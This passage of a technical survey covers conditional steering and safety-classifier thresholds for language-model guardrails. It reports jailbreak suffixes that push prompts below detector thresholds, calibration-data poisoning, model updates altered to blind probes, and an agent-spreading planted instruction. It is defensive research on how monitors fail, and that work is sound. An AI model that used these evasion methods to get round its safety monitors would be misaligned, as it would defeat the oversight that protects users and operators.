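On Llama 3 8B, attackers who pretended to have a different role succeeded 90.3% of the time with no access rules. Writing the rules into the prompt cut that to 27.8%, and the three-zone gate cut it to 9.3%, while answers took 14% longer. These results concern company secrets, and dangerous knowledge may not form equally distinct clusters.

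### A gate for each neuron

CAST steers only when a condition is met, but it then adds the whole steering vector. Fereidouni and colleagues use two further gates to also select which neurons to steer.

One gate is fixed in advance. It measures how well each neuron's activation separates toxic from non-toxic examples, using AUROC, and keeps only neurons that clearly do better than chance. With 700 examples of each kind, a neuron has to score below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. (A neuron well below 0.5 is just as informative, since it is lower on toxic text.)

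The other gate runs at every token. It models each neuron's activations as two bell curves, one for toxic text and one for non-toxic text, and steers the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve than under the non-toxic one.

The researchers tried many steering strengths and compared the lowest toxicity each method reached with limited damage to the model. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) could rise by at most 5%, and the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, could fall by at most 3%.

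| Steering on Gemma 3 4B | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| None | 6.52% |
| CAST | 3.70% |
| CAST with neuron gates | 2.14% |
| Strength set by a probe | 3.52% |
| Strength set by a probe, with neuron gates | 0.48% |

The best result came with a 2.9% drop in MMLU, close to the maximum allowed. The improvement was smaller on Qwen 3 1.7B, where toxicity with the probe fell from 4.06% to 2.32% with both neuron gates, and to 1.86% with only the gate that runs at every token.

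That gate assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally common, which Fereidouni and colleagues list as a limitation. If only 1% of text were toxic, the same rule would steer a neuron only when its value was at least 99 times as likely under the toxic curve as under the non-toxic one. This is the price rule's base-rate correction applied to single neurons.

### What gating cost on an image model

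Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured how a gate trades safety against quality in Infinity, a text-to-image model. They steered with a linear map, which rescales and shifts each activation instead of adding the same vector to all of them. They used an automatic classifier to count unsafe images generated from unsafe prompts. To track quality on ordinary captions, they used a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption.

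| Steering on Infinity | Unsafe images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.74% | 0.33 |
| No gate | 0.00% | 0.07 |
| Loose gate | 13.48% | 0.25 |
| Tighter, distance-based gate | 2.61% | 0.16 |

Without a gate, the steered model produced no unsafe images, but only because its output was close to noise.

The loose gate acts only on activations inside a box drawn around those of known unsafe examples. A box fits the unsafe region poorly, so it can include harmless activations and still miss harmful ones. The distance-based gate acts on activations close enough to the centre of the unsafe examples. It measures distance relative to how much those examples vary in each direction, so its boundary is an ellipsoid fitted to their spread.

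Neither gate was better on both quality and safety. The loose gate recovered most of the quality but let through about five times as many unsafe images as the distance-based one. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 230 prompts, a tenth of the dataset's 2,300 pairs, in which case 13.48% would be 31 images and 2.61% would be 6. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because each row shows the best configuration for its combination and steering strength also varied. It was 0.5 with no gate, 1.0 with the loose gate and 0.25 with the distance-based one.

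Much of the trade-off came from the steering method. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a small neural network to move unsafe activations toward safe ones, and penalized it for changing activations that were already safe. With the same loose gate, this network left 4.78% of images unsafe and kept the CLIP score at 0.32, almost the unsteered value. If steering barely alters harmless activations, steering them by mistake does little damage.

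### Lowering the threshold in AutoSteer

AutoSteer is a gate for models that read images. A trained classifier scores each request, and the system steers the model toward refusal if the score exceeds a threshold, τ. Park and colleagues tested several thresholds and found that lowering τ reduced both successful attacks and the usefulness of answers. They kept τ at 0.5, the value AutoSteer's developers had used, as a reasonable balance.

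How good that balance looks depends on which harmless prompts are tested. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, AutoSteer cut successful attacks on SPA-VL from 40.8% to 9.1%, while the MM-Vet score fell only from 35.6 to 35.5. With AutoSteer, however, the smaller 7B model refused 62.4% of the safe but suspicious-looking prompts in XSTest, compared with 4.0% without steering. On OR-Bench, a harder set of the same kind, refusals rose from 23.4% to 89.3%. Ordinary benchmarks contain few prompts near the threshold, so they can miss most of a gate's false positives. Park and colleagues were testing AutoSteer as a competitor to their own method, but they searched for good settings and used the developers' threshold.

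### Gates that switch off on unfamiliar inputs

Dalili and colleagues designed a gate that weakens steering on inputs unlike the data used to fit it. They fitted their steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so there was no reason to think it would help with arithmetic.

The gate gives each prompt an unfamiliarity score, based on how far its activations lie from the fitting examples. It then finds r, the share of reference prompts that are less unfamiliar. The steering strength is multiplied by

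g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p)),

where p is a setting chosen by the operator. With p at 0.7, a prompt more unfamiliar than 85% of the reference prompts gets half the steering, and one more unfamiliar than all of them gets none. The system computes g once, at the end of the prompt, and uses it for the whole answer.

The table shows what the gate achieved on Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Truthful and informative | School mathematics | General knowledge |
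|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Steering without the gate | 67.6% | 0.6% | 44.4% |
| Steering with the gate | 63.6% | 49.5% | 61.6% |

Adding the gate lowered truthfulness by 4 points but completely restored the other two abilities. That is an excellent tradeoff for a vector meant to improve answers on one subject.

A steering vector meant to prevent harmful answers has to work on new attacks, which are often unlike old ones. But the gate would allow little or no steering on an attack unlike anything in the reference data. Dalili and colleagues do not measure this. All the unfamiliar inputs they tested were harmless questions from standard benchmarks. They also steered models away from toxic text, but with the gate turned off, so those results don't show how the gate would treat an unfamiliar attack.

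Their figures on harmless prompts suggest that the risk is real. On TruthfulQA itself, the gate kept 85% of the steering on average. It kept only 50% on Natural Questions, which also asks factual questions and was presented with the same instructions. It kept 7% on the mathematics questions and almost none on the general knowledge questions. In those last two sets, worked examples preceded each question, and the researchers attribute the scores to this change of format as well as the change of subject. If a change of format can weaken the steering on harmless prompts, it could also weaken it on a harmful request in an unusual format.

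A simpler version of the gate, based on distances to the nearest examples, was also very sensitive to its reference distance. Raising that distance from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile cut mathematics accuracy on Llama from 47.5% to 11.6%. An operator who raises it to keep the safeguard active on more unfamiliar inputs could therefore lose much of the quality the gate was meant to protect.

Unlike the gate of Dalili and colleagues, the company gate of Zhang and colleagues acts more strongly on unfamiliar queries. Its risk score is the distance from permitted queries, so an unusual query gets more steering or a refusal. This protects against unfamiliar attacks, but it also affects honest users with unusual questions. The distance-based image gate resembles that of Dalili and colleagues more closely, since it acts only near known unsafe examples. A designer who wants to keep quality high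 could leave unfamiliar inputs unsteered but send them to a separate classifier.

### A closed gate or a weak vector

A harmful answer can get past conditional steering because the gate never acted, or because it acted and the vector failed to change the answer. Let D be the detection rate, u₀ the share of harmful answers among the attacks the gate missed, and u₁ the share among those it steered. The overall share of attacks that succeed is

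(1 − D) · u₀ + D · u₁.

Suppose D is 90%, u₀ is 50% and u₁ is 10%. Then 14% of attacks succeed, and most of those successes come from requests the gate flagged. Changing the threshold so that D rises to 95% lowers the success rate only to 12%, and more harmless requests get steered as well. With D still at 90%, a better vector that cuts u₁ to 2% lowers the success rate to 6.8% with no new false positives.

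Most published results give only the combined effect of the trigger and the steering. AutoSteer, for example, lowered the success rate of FigStep, a family of image attacks, only from 61.6% to 56.2% on the 13B model. These figures alone don't show whether its classifier missed the attacks or its steering failed.

Some comparisons show whether the gate or the steering vector failed. On a second image model, Z-Image, Chrabąszcz and colleagues put their distance-based gate in front of five different steering methods. All five left exactly 34.78% of images unsafe, slightly more than the 33.91% without steering. Five methods would be unlikely to match exactly if they were changing the images, so the gate almost certainly stayed closed. Without a gate, all five lowered the unsafe share to between 1.74% and 10.87%, so a stronger vector would not have helped.

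Park and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which the steering vector was at fault. They kept their risk score the same and changed only the vector. Without steering, 59.3% of FigStep attacks on the 7B model succeeded. A single refusal vector shared by all requests, applied at a middle layer, lowered that only to 56.8%. A vector computed for each request, pointing from its own activations toward those of a typical refusal, lowered it to 12.2%. Lee and colleagues saw a related problem when they combined rules that removed refusals for some subjects with rules that added them for others. The rules could conflict, and the added refusals became less reliable.

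An operator can check for both failures by recording whether the gate acts on each harmful test prompt, then running the same prompts with the gate held open. *PatchBench* (2026) allows a similar comparison because it uses the same refusal vector and strength for constant and conditional steering, leaving the gate as the main difference. Users can't run such a check, and they see a steered answer as ordinary text with no refusal marker, so hidden steering in a public product is hard to notice. This concern arises with Claude Fable 5.

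Even if the gate activates and the steering vector works, the user may get a bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* treats this as a separate problem from triggers that become unstable when the subject changes. It steers the model first toward refusal, then gradually toward a safe alternative as the model writes, so the answer can explain the refusal and still offer some help.

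## Thresholds that do not hold on real traffic or after a model update

Every gate described so far, whether it refuses, falls back or steers, has a threshold based on scores collected on particular prompts with a particular version of the model. Once the gate is running, users write other prompts and developers update the model. The threshold τ stays the same, but the share of benign requests that score above it can change a great deal.

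### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Engineers call a gate "calibrated" if its scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 90% of the requests scored 0.9 are harmful. They also use the word when the threshold keeps its intended false positive rate on the traffic the gate receives.

The usual measure of the probabilities is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts a scorer's verdicts into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right, and averages the gaps:

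ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a guard model gives 100 verdicts. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

Better-calibrated probabilities do not necessarily change a gate's decisions. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling cut each model's expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest, 0.368, and flagged 85% of benign items. Its ECE was 0.030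 on harmful items but 0.730 on benign ones.

A threshold can also work well with poor probabilities, since the budget rule uses only the order of the scores. But accurate probabilities don't keep the false positive rate steady. A gate with perfectly accurate probabilities might stop 0.1% of benign requests before a security firm signs up, and 5% of the firm's benign requests might score above τ. If the firm accounts for a tenth of benign traffic, the false positive rate rises to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, although every score may still be a correct probability.

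Confidence ratings that a model states in words can be well calibrated but work poorly with a threshold. Chegini and colleagues found such ratings much worse than token probabilities when false positives had to stay at 1%. Hu found them better calibrated than token probabilities for every model that offered both. The two studies used different models, but their results are compatible, because a handful of round numbers can be accurate on average and still leave no useful place to set a threshold.

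Dedicated guard models have the same problem in a milder form. In Hu's tests they raised fewer false alarms than the general models and had better calibrated scores, but several missed more harm of kinds that their documentation doesn't cover. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text, instead of predicting a one-word verdict. Its ECE averaged 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, though Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe text above safe text. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked better by about five points, but at the customary threshold of 0.5 its F1 was 68.9 and the new guard's was 77.6. The comparison used 0.5 for every model, so part of Qwen3Guard's lower F1 may come from a badly placed threshold that an operator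 could move.

A score's ranking of inputs tends to hold up longer than its calibrated probabilities or a fixed threshold. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found this in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* when they tested a score based on a model's attention patterns on inputs unlike those it was built on. An operator who checks only AUROC, which measures ranking, would therefore notice the problem late.

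### Tidy prompts and real users

The largest test of whether thresholds carry over to real traffic is the one by Tehabsim and colleagues. They compared four detectors that read a model's internal signals:

- MTK, which tracks how close a prompt lies to stored benign and malicious prompts at each layer;
- GradSafe, which compares the gradients a prompt produces (the directions in which training on it would change the weights) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts;
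- HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the hidden states;
- an ordinary linear activation probe.

The researchers used a perplexity filter, which flags stretches of improbable text, as a baseline. They tested all five on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published jailbreaks.

Each threshold was first set for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of neatly written instructions. On other Dolly prompts, the MTK detector stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. With so small a calibration set, chance could account for a true rate of up to about 9%, but most combinations were above that.

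Dolly prompts score lower than what people type into a chatbot, so thresholds set on Dolly are too low for real traffic. The small sample size did not cause the problem, because MTK flagged fewer benign prompts when calibrated on equally few ToxicChat prompts than it did with the Dolly threshold. A few suspicious users were not the cause either, since removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little. Dolly prompts scored especially low on MTK and the probe because their stored or training examples of benign text included other Dolly prompts. Thresholds moved between ToxicChat and WildChat also produced errors, but smaller ones.

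The misplaced thresholds also flattered the detectors. The table shows results on Llama-2, with detection averaged over the twelve families.

| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
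| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

MTK has the best result of the five in the third column, but much of its detection came from a threshold low enough to stop nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. When thresholds were set on ToxicChat for a 1% false-positive rate, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, even though their average AUROCs reached 0.962.

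### From 11% to 100% detection in two points

One of the twelve families, labeled SAA, consists of prompts that share a template and a single underlying request, and differ mainly in a machine-tuned ending. MTK ranked these prompts well on Llama-2, with an AUROC of 0.942. It caught 11.4% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a rate of 7.6%.

Prompts this similar get nearly the same score, and on Llama-2 that score was just under the threshold. The test used 500 benign prompts, so the two false positive rates correspond to 27 and 38 flagged prompts. Lowering the threshold enough to flag those 11 extra benign prompts also caught almost the whole family. The earlier bell-curve model, which spreads harmful scores widely, would have predicted about 73% detection at the stricter setting. A threshold set on 200 prompts for a 5% false positive rate typically misses that rate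 by about 1.5 percentage points by chance, so the choice of calibration prompts could largely decide whether such a gate stops this attack.

Allowing slightly more false positives would have fixed the problem on Llama-2. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but detected only 0.2% of the family, and small changes in the threshold did not fix this. The researchers treat it as a stable miss. To check that the result did not depend on one request, they attached the released endings to 850 different harmful requests. MTK detected 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, compared with 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests without the endings. The attackers had not tuned the endings to evade MTK, but the endings still pushed most scores below its threshold.

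The perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at a 1% budget, because those prompts end in improbable text. It did poorly on attacks written in fluent prose, and its average detection rate across all attack families was at most 17.1% at that budget. It could complement an internal detector but not replace one.

### Catching one attack at the expense of others

Detectors such as MTK depend on a set of reference examples as well as a calibration set. MTK scores each new prompt by comparing it with 1,600 stored prompts, half benign and half malicious. At each layer, it counts how many malicious prompts are closer to the new prompt than its nearest benign neighbours are. Another program then flags patterns of counts that would be unusual for benign text.

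The score therefore measures how unusual a prompt is relative to the bank, which is not necessarily how harmful it is. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious neighbours ahead of the benign ones than ordinary benign prompts did. When the researchers drew new banks at random and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

They then replaced 200 of the malicious prompts in the bank with prompts resembling SAA and reset the threshold for a 5% budget. Each figure in the table is an average over three banks, so the starting values differ somewhat from those in the single runs above.

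| Model | SAA detected, before and after | Other eleven families, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0%, 70.6% | 61.0%, 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 100% | 78.5%, 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1%, 100% | 56.3%, 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 9.5% |

The detector learned to detect SAA on three models. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, its detection of other attack families fell by six or seven points. The small drop on Llama-2 is weak evidence of the same effect, because swapping in ordinary malicious prompts lowered detection of the other families just as much. On Mistral, the change severely reduced detection of almost every attack. An operator who adds examples of a recent attack to such a bank has to test all the older attacks again.

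Tehabsim and colleagues also found signs that published results reflect lucky random draws. Across 50 random seeds, the seed set in MTK's public release gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about why, and recommend reporting results over several banks.

The study's chat models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. WildChat's benign labels come from an automatic system, some detectors are adapted from code written for other models, and no detector had as much training data as a large developer can produce. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to a commercial gate. The attackers submitted public prompts and did nothing to evade these detectors, so determined attackers would probably do better than the tables suggest.

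### A threshold that holds and stops the wrong attacks

Luo and colleagues tested whether a correctly set threshold stops the attacks that would have worked or those the model would have refused anyway. They disguised 100 harmful requests with five kinds of jailbreak and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B. The disguises raised the share of harmful answers from 5% to 27%, while the risk score separated harmful requests from benign ones less accurately.

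The gate was set to allow a 5% false positive rate, and its actual rate was 5.7%, so by the usual test the threshold held. But it blocked 42.5% of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway and only 14.8% of the 27 that would have succeeded, so 23 working jailbreaks got through. Successful attacks tended to score lower than failed ones, probably because disguising a request so that the model misses the harm also lowers a score computed inside the model.

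The gate still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking with the same number of false positives. Only 27 attacks succeeded, but the reversal also appeared with other target models, other families of attack and a second judge of the answers. It seems partly avoidable. A scorer trained on the same internal features to predict whether attacks worked had an AUROC of 0.930 on these prompts, though this fell to 0.725 on a different collection of jailbreaks.

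### After a model update

An activation probe is especially vulnerable to model updates because its inputs are the model's activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on one version of a model, set the threshold τ for a 1% false positive rate, then replaced the model with its successor without changing the probe or τ. They ran 18 such tests on 16 public updates. They say a gate "fails closed" if its false positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less.

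The table gives six of the tests. A base model has learned only to continue text, and an instruct model has had further training to follow requests.

| Update | False positives, multiple of old rate | Detection, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
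| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen 2 7B to 2.5 7B, instruct | 1.0 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, instruct | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple in the table differs slightly from the ratio of those two figures because it averages ratios over many random splits of the data. In the last row, the gate failed open and its detection rate fell by half. AUROC barely changed in either case, and a published AUROC-based test for outdated probes flagged none of the 18.

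A shift in the scores explains most of this. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold τ is 2.33, so 1% of benign requests exceed it. After an update, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The threshold is now only (2.33 − 1)/1.2 = 1.11 standard deviations above the average, and 13% of benign requests exceed it. If the update shifts and stretches the harmful scores in the same way, the ranking of harmful and benign scores stays the same, so AUROC does not change.

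Shire and Kim tested this explanation by applying only the change in average and spread to the old scores. In 63 tests with preregistered predictions, this predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases. The predictions were less accurate where the rate had changed noticeably, with 17 of 22 cases inside that margin.

It is less certain how often updates do this damage. Eight of the nine tests in the first half of the study failed closed. In the second half, two failed closed and one failed open. The updates in the first half mostly turned base models into instruct models, a larger change than most operators would make while a gate is running. But the two halves also used different prompt formats, so the researchers can't attribute the difference in failures to the kind of update. After each of four later training steps on models that already followed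 instructions, the false positive rate was between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters.

Safety training may disrupt a probe's threshold more than other training does. Shire and Kim gave one Mistral model brief extra training on either general instructions or examples of safe behaviour. After training on safety data that did not overlap with their test prompts, the threshold's error was 5.5 to 5.8 times as large as after training on general data. The safety training seemed to move the activations of benign prompts toward the region that the probe classifies as harmful, though the researchers call this an interpretation. They ran each kind of training only once, so chance could account for some of the gap.

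An operator can easily check for this problem by saving the benign prompts used to set τ, running them through the new model, and counting how many now exceed the threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check caught 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while the rule based on AUROC caught 1.9%. The check also correctly cleared 88.6% of the remaining cases.

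### New tasks for an agent guardrail

A threshold can fail without any change to the model if users bring new kinds of work. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) studied a guardrail for AI agents that pass messages to one another. An attacker may plant an instruction in an email that each agent obeys and passes on. The guardrail looks for this by measuring how much of an agent's reply repeats the text that agent retrieved.

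Xiao set the guardrail's threshold on 192 legitimate replies from each of two OpenAI models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, and the guardrail flagged none of them. The test then used 192 other legitimate replies per model, with newly worded requests and differently formatted source records. The guardrail flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

The threshold raised no false alerts on the 192 old tasks. By Tong and colleagues' calculation, this puts the true false-alert rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence, but only for tasks like those, and the new tasks were different. In an earlier round of Xiao's experiments, calibration and testing used the same request templates, and the threshold raised no false alerts.

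At the stricter threshold, the guardrail also missed nearly all the real cases. Of 19 replies that carried a planted instruction to two further agents, it caught one, down from 11 at its default threshold of 0.5. At the default, it had also flagged 70 of Luna's legitimate replies and 98 of Sol's, mostly where the user had asked for a quotation or for a template to be reused. A reply that copies a text on request resembles one that spreads an instruction, so the problem was in the score and no change of threshold could have fixed it.

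The experiment was small and artificial. Half the legitimate tasks involved heavy copying, which is surely more than in ordinary email, so the percentages do not predict what would happen in an office. The wording and the formats also changed together, so nobody can tell which caused the problem. Still, the results show that a clean calibration run proves little about tasks it did not contain.

### Resetting the threshold

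One remedy is to reset the threshold τ using benign prompts that match current conditions. This works well for false positives after a model update. Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored benign prompts with the new model and set a new threshold from those scores. This brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests where they tried it. They did not have to retrain the probe or relabel the prompts.

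Resetting τ does not necessarily restore the detection rate. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, detection after the reset was 35.1%, below the 39.6% before the update and far below the 79.1% with the misplaced threshold. If the gate had been failing closed, an operator should expect to catch fewer attacks after resetting τ. A more elaborate repair, which maps the new activations back onto the old ones, preserved the ranking but often left the false positive rate well off target.

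An operator can use stored prompts to correct a threshold for a new model, but correcting it for new users requires recent traffic and knowing which requests are benign. The labels introduce a bias, as Bista and colleagues note for email filters, because the messages confirmed as legitimate are often those the filter cleared automatically. Suppose an operator sets a threshold to block 1% of benign requests and recalibrates it every month using only the requests that got through. The highest-scoring 1% of benign requests are missing from that set, so the new threshold blocks another 1% of the remainder. After ten months, the safeguard would block 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of benign requests. To avoid this, someone also has to review a sample of the blocked requests.

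Companies increasingly promise business customers that no human will read their traffic. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to estimate a guard's mistakes without human review, using a second model that predicts whether each verdict is right. They trained it on public datasets and tested it on one it had not seen, holding out each of 13 in turn. Among the versions that gave probabilities, the best calibrated had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206, meaning its confidence was off by about 20 percentage points on average. That is too inaccurate to check a 1% false positive rate. This version still ranked verdicts usefully, with an AUROC of 0.781, so an operator could send the most doubtful ones to a stronger automatic check.

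### What conformal thresholds assume

*ConformalGuard* uses conformal calibration, whose guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the next benign case would not change the probability of the sequence. Future benign requests therefore have to resemble past ones.

Bista and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by calibrating on legitimate email from one archive and testing on another. With a 1% limit, a fine-tuned BERT classifier calibrated on Enron business email flagged 2.1% of the legitimate messages in a different public archive. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% when calibrated on that archive and tested on Enron. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 1% in both directions. These failures are modest compared with MTK's 27.2%, but both archives consist of ordinary email, and an operator with a strict limit on false alarms would still get twice the expected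 complaints.

A safety margin can absorb some of the shift. *CARE* (2026) describes a safety layer that controls how often medical summaries leave out important information. When thresholds set on one dataset were used on another, the violation rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The rate had started well below the limit, which left room for error. *CARE* stresses that its guarantee doesn't apply to such transfers and advises recalibrating for each new setting. For a gate with a limit of 0.1%, a comparable margin would lower the detection rate, which is seldom high enough to allow that.

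The conformal guarantee also ends whenever the scorer changes. Bista and colleagues recommend finishing training, freezing the scorer, collecting fresh legitimate examples, setting the threshold on them, and only then deploying. They also recommend recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt, and rejecting a scorer if the required threshold catches too little, as happened with GPT-4o's single-run scores.

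### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker who can add to the benign examples used for recalibration can move the threshold τ. With 1,000 examples and a 1% false-positive limit, about ten examples may score above the threshold. Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts with very high scores to the benign examples. These used up the limit, so the threshold rose above the scores of all the benign prompts, and the gate then flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. In four of the nine tests, five such prompts were enough to lower detection by ten points.

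Operators can't detect this attack by monitoring false positives, because a safeguard with too high a threshold rarely flags harmless requests. A sudden drop in the share of traffic flagged would be a clue, though operators might mistake it for an improvement.

Recalibrating on unlabelled live traffic is riskier still, because attackers write part of that traffic. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps τ at the same rank among recent scores as before the update. When harmful requests made up 1% of traffic before and after the update, the false positive rate stayed within 10% of its target. When their share rose to 5%, they filled the top ranks and pushed τ upward. Detection fell to between 20.5% and 22.9% on one of the two datasets, and to about 4% or 5% when a quarter of the traffic was harmful. A wave of attacks therefore makes the gate more permissive, even if no attacker intends it.

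The operator has to choose between resetting τ on stored prompts, which can be protected but go out of date, and resetting it on live traffic, which is current but which attackers can manipulate. A reasonable compromise, which neither study tests, is to reset τ on protected prompts, check the result against reviewed samples of recent traffic, and have a person review any large change before it takes effect.

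Someone who controls the update could do subtler damage. Shire and Kim trained altered versions of a Mistral model to lower the probe's scores on one category of harm and leave everything else unchanged. For one of three categories, this worked in three of five attempts without disturbing AUROC or the estimated false positive rate. Rescoring a secret set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category after each update revealed all of those cases. However, the researchers designed this check after seeing the attack, and no attacker had a chance to adapt to it. The check protects only the categories in the set and works only while the prompts stay secret.

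## Harm spread over long inputs, conversations and agent actions

A gate has to make a single decision, but a long input can produce thousands of scores. A probe scores every token of a pasted codebase, and a guard for AI agents may score every command in a task that runs all night. The operator has to combine these scores, and depending on the method, a threshold τ that works well on short prompts can fail on long ones.

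### Averages and maximums

Averaging a probe's values over every token dilutes the effect of a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If 50 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt are harmful, they carry 0.5% of the weight in a plain average. Suppose the probe's raw value is 6 on those tokens and −3 on all the others. The average is −2.955, which gives a score of 0.0495, while a prompt with no harmful tokens scores 0.0474. No practical threshold separates the two. In a 100-token prompt, the same 50 tokens would raise the score to 0.82.

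Taking the maximum causes the opposite error. Harmful tokens count fully however long the prompt is, but so does any harmless token with a stray high score. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores above τ, independently of the rest. A harmless 1,000-token prompt then has a 1% chance of triggering the gate, a 10,000-token prompt has a 9.5% chance, and a 900,000-token prompt triggers it almost every time.

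Anthropic's probe averages over 16 tokens and acts on the highest average, which is a compromise between the two.

### Google DeepMind's test on very long prompts

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues compared several such compromises on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes had to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble defensive security work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming.

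The researchers deliberately made the test data differ from the training data. They trained on about 3,200 examples, which were nearly all short and included only 41 multi-turn attacks. The ordinary benign prompts in the test were all about code, unlike those used to set thresholds. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built them by surrounding a request with code from public repositories, and placed the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They used no long prompts to train the main probes or set thresholds, partly because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

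The simplest probe averages over all n tokens:

(1/n) Σ w·xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j. The moving-average probe keeps the same weights w but updates a running value,

mⱼ = 0.5 · (w·xⱼ) + 0.5 · mⱼ₋₁,

and uses the highest mⱼ. Half the weight is always on the latest token, so this probe behaves much like a maximum.

An attention probe learns which tokens matter. A small neural network turns each xⱼ into a list yⱼ, and two learned vectors, q for importance and v for risk, give

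Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ).

The probe computes this with several pairs of vectors, called heads, and adds the results. The importance weights work well on short prompts, but every extra token adds to the denominator. If each of 50 harmful tokens gets 500 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they hold 96% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but 2.7% in a 900,000-token prompt.

MultiMax drops the importance weights and takes each head's highest value:

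Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

The rolling-window probe applies the attention formula to every run of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest result, so a harmful token shares attention weight with only nine neighbours instead of a whole codebase.

The table gives error rates for long prompts, multi-turn conversations and short attacks wrapped in published jailbreaks. The benign conversations discuss security but never turn malicious.

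| Scorer | Long attacks missed | Long benign flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn benign flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 70.5% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 3.0% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
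| Rolling window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 8.7% |

In the paper's results, the attention probe flagged no long benign prompts and missed most long attacks, as expected from dilution. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes the probe as triggering too often on long inputs.

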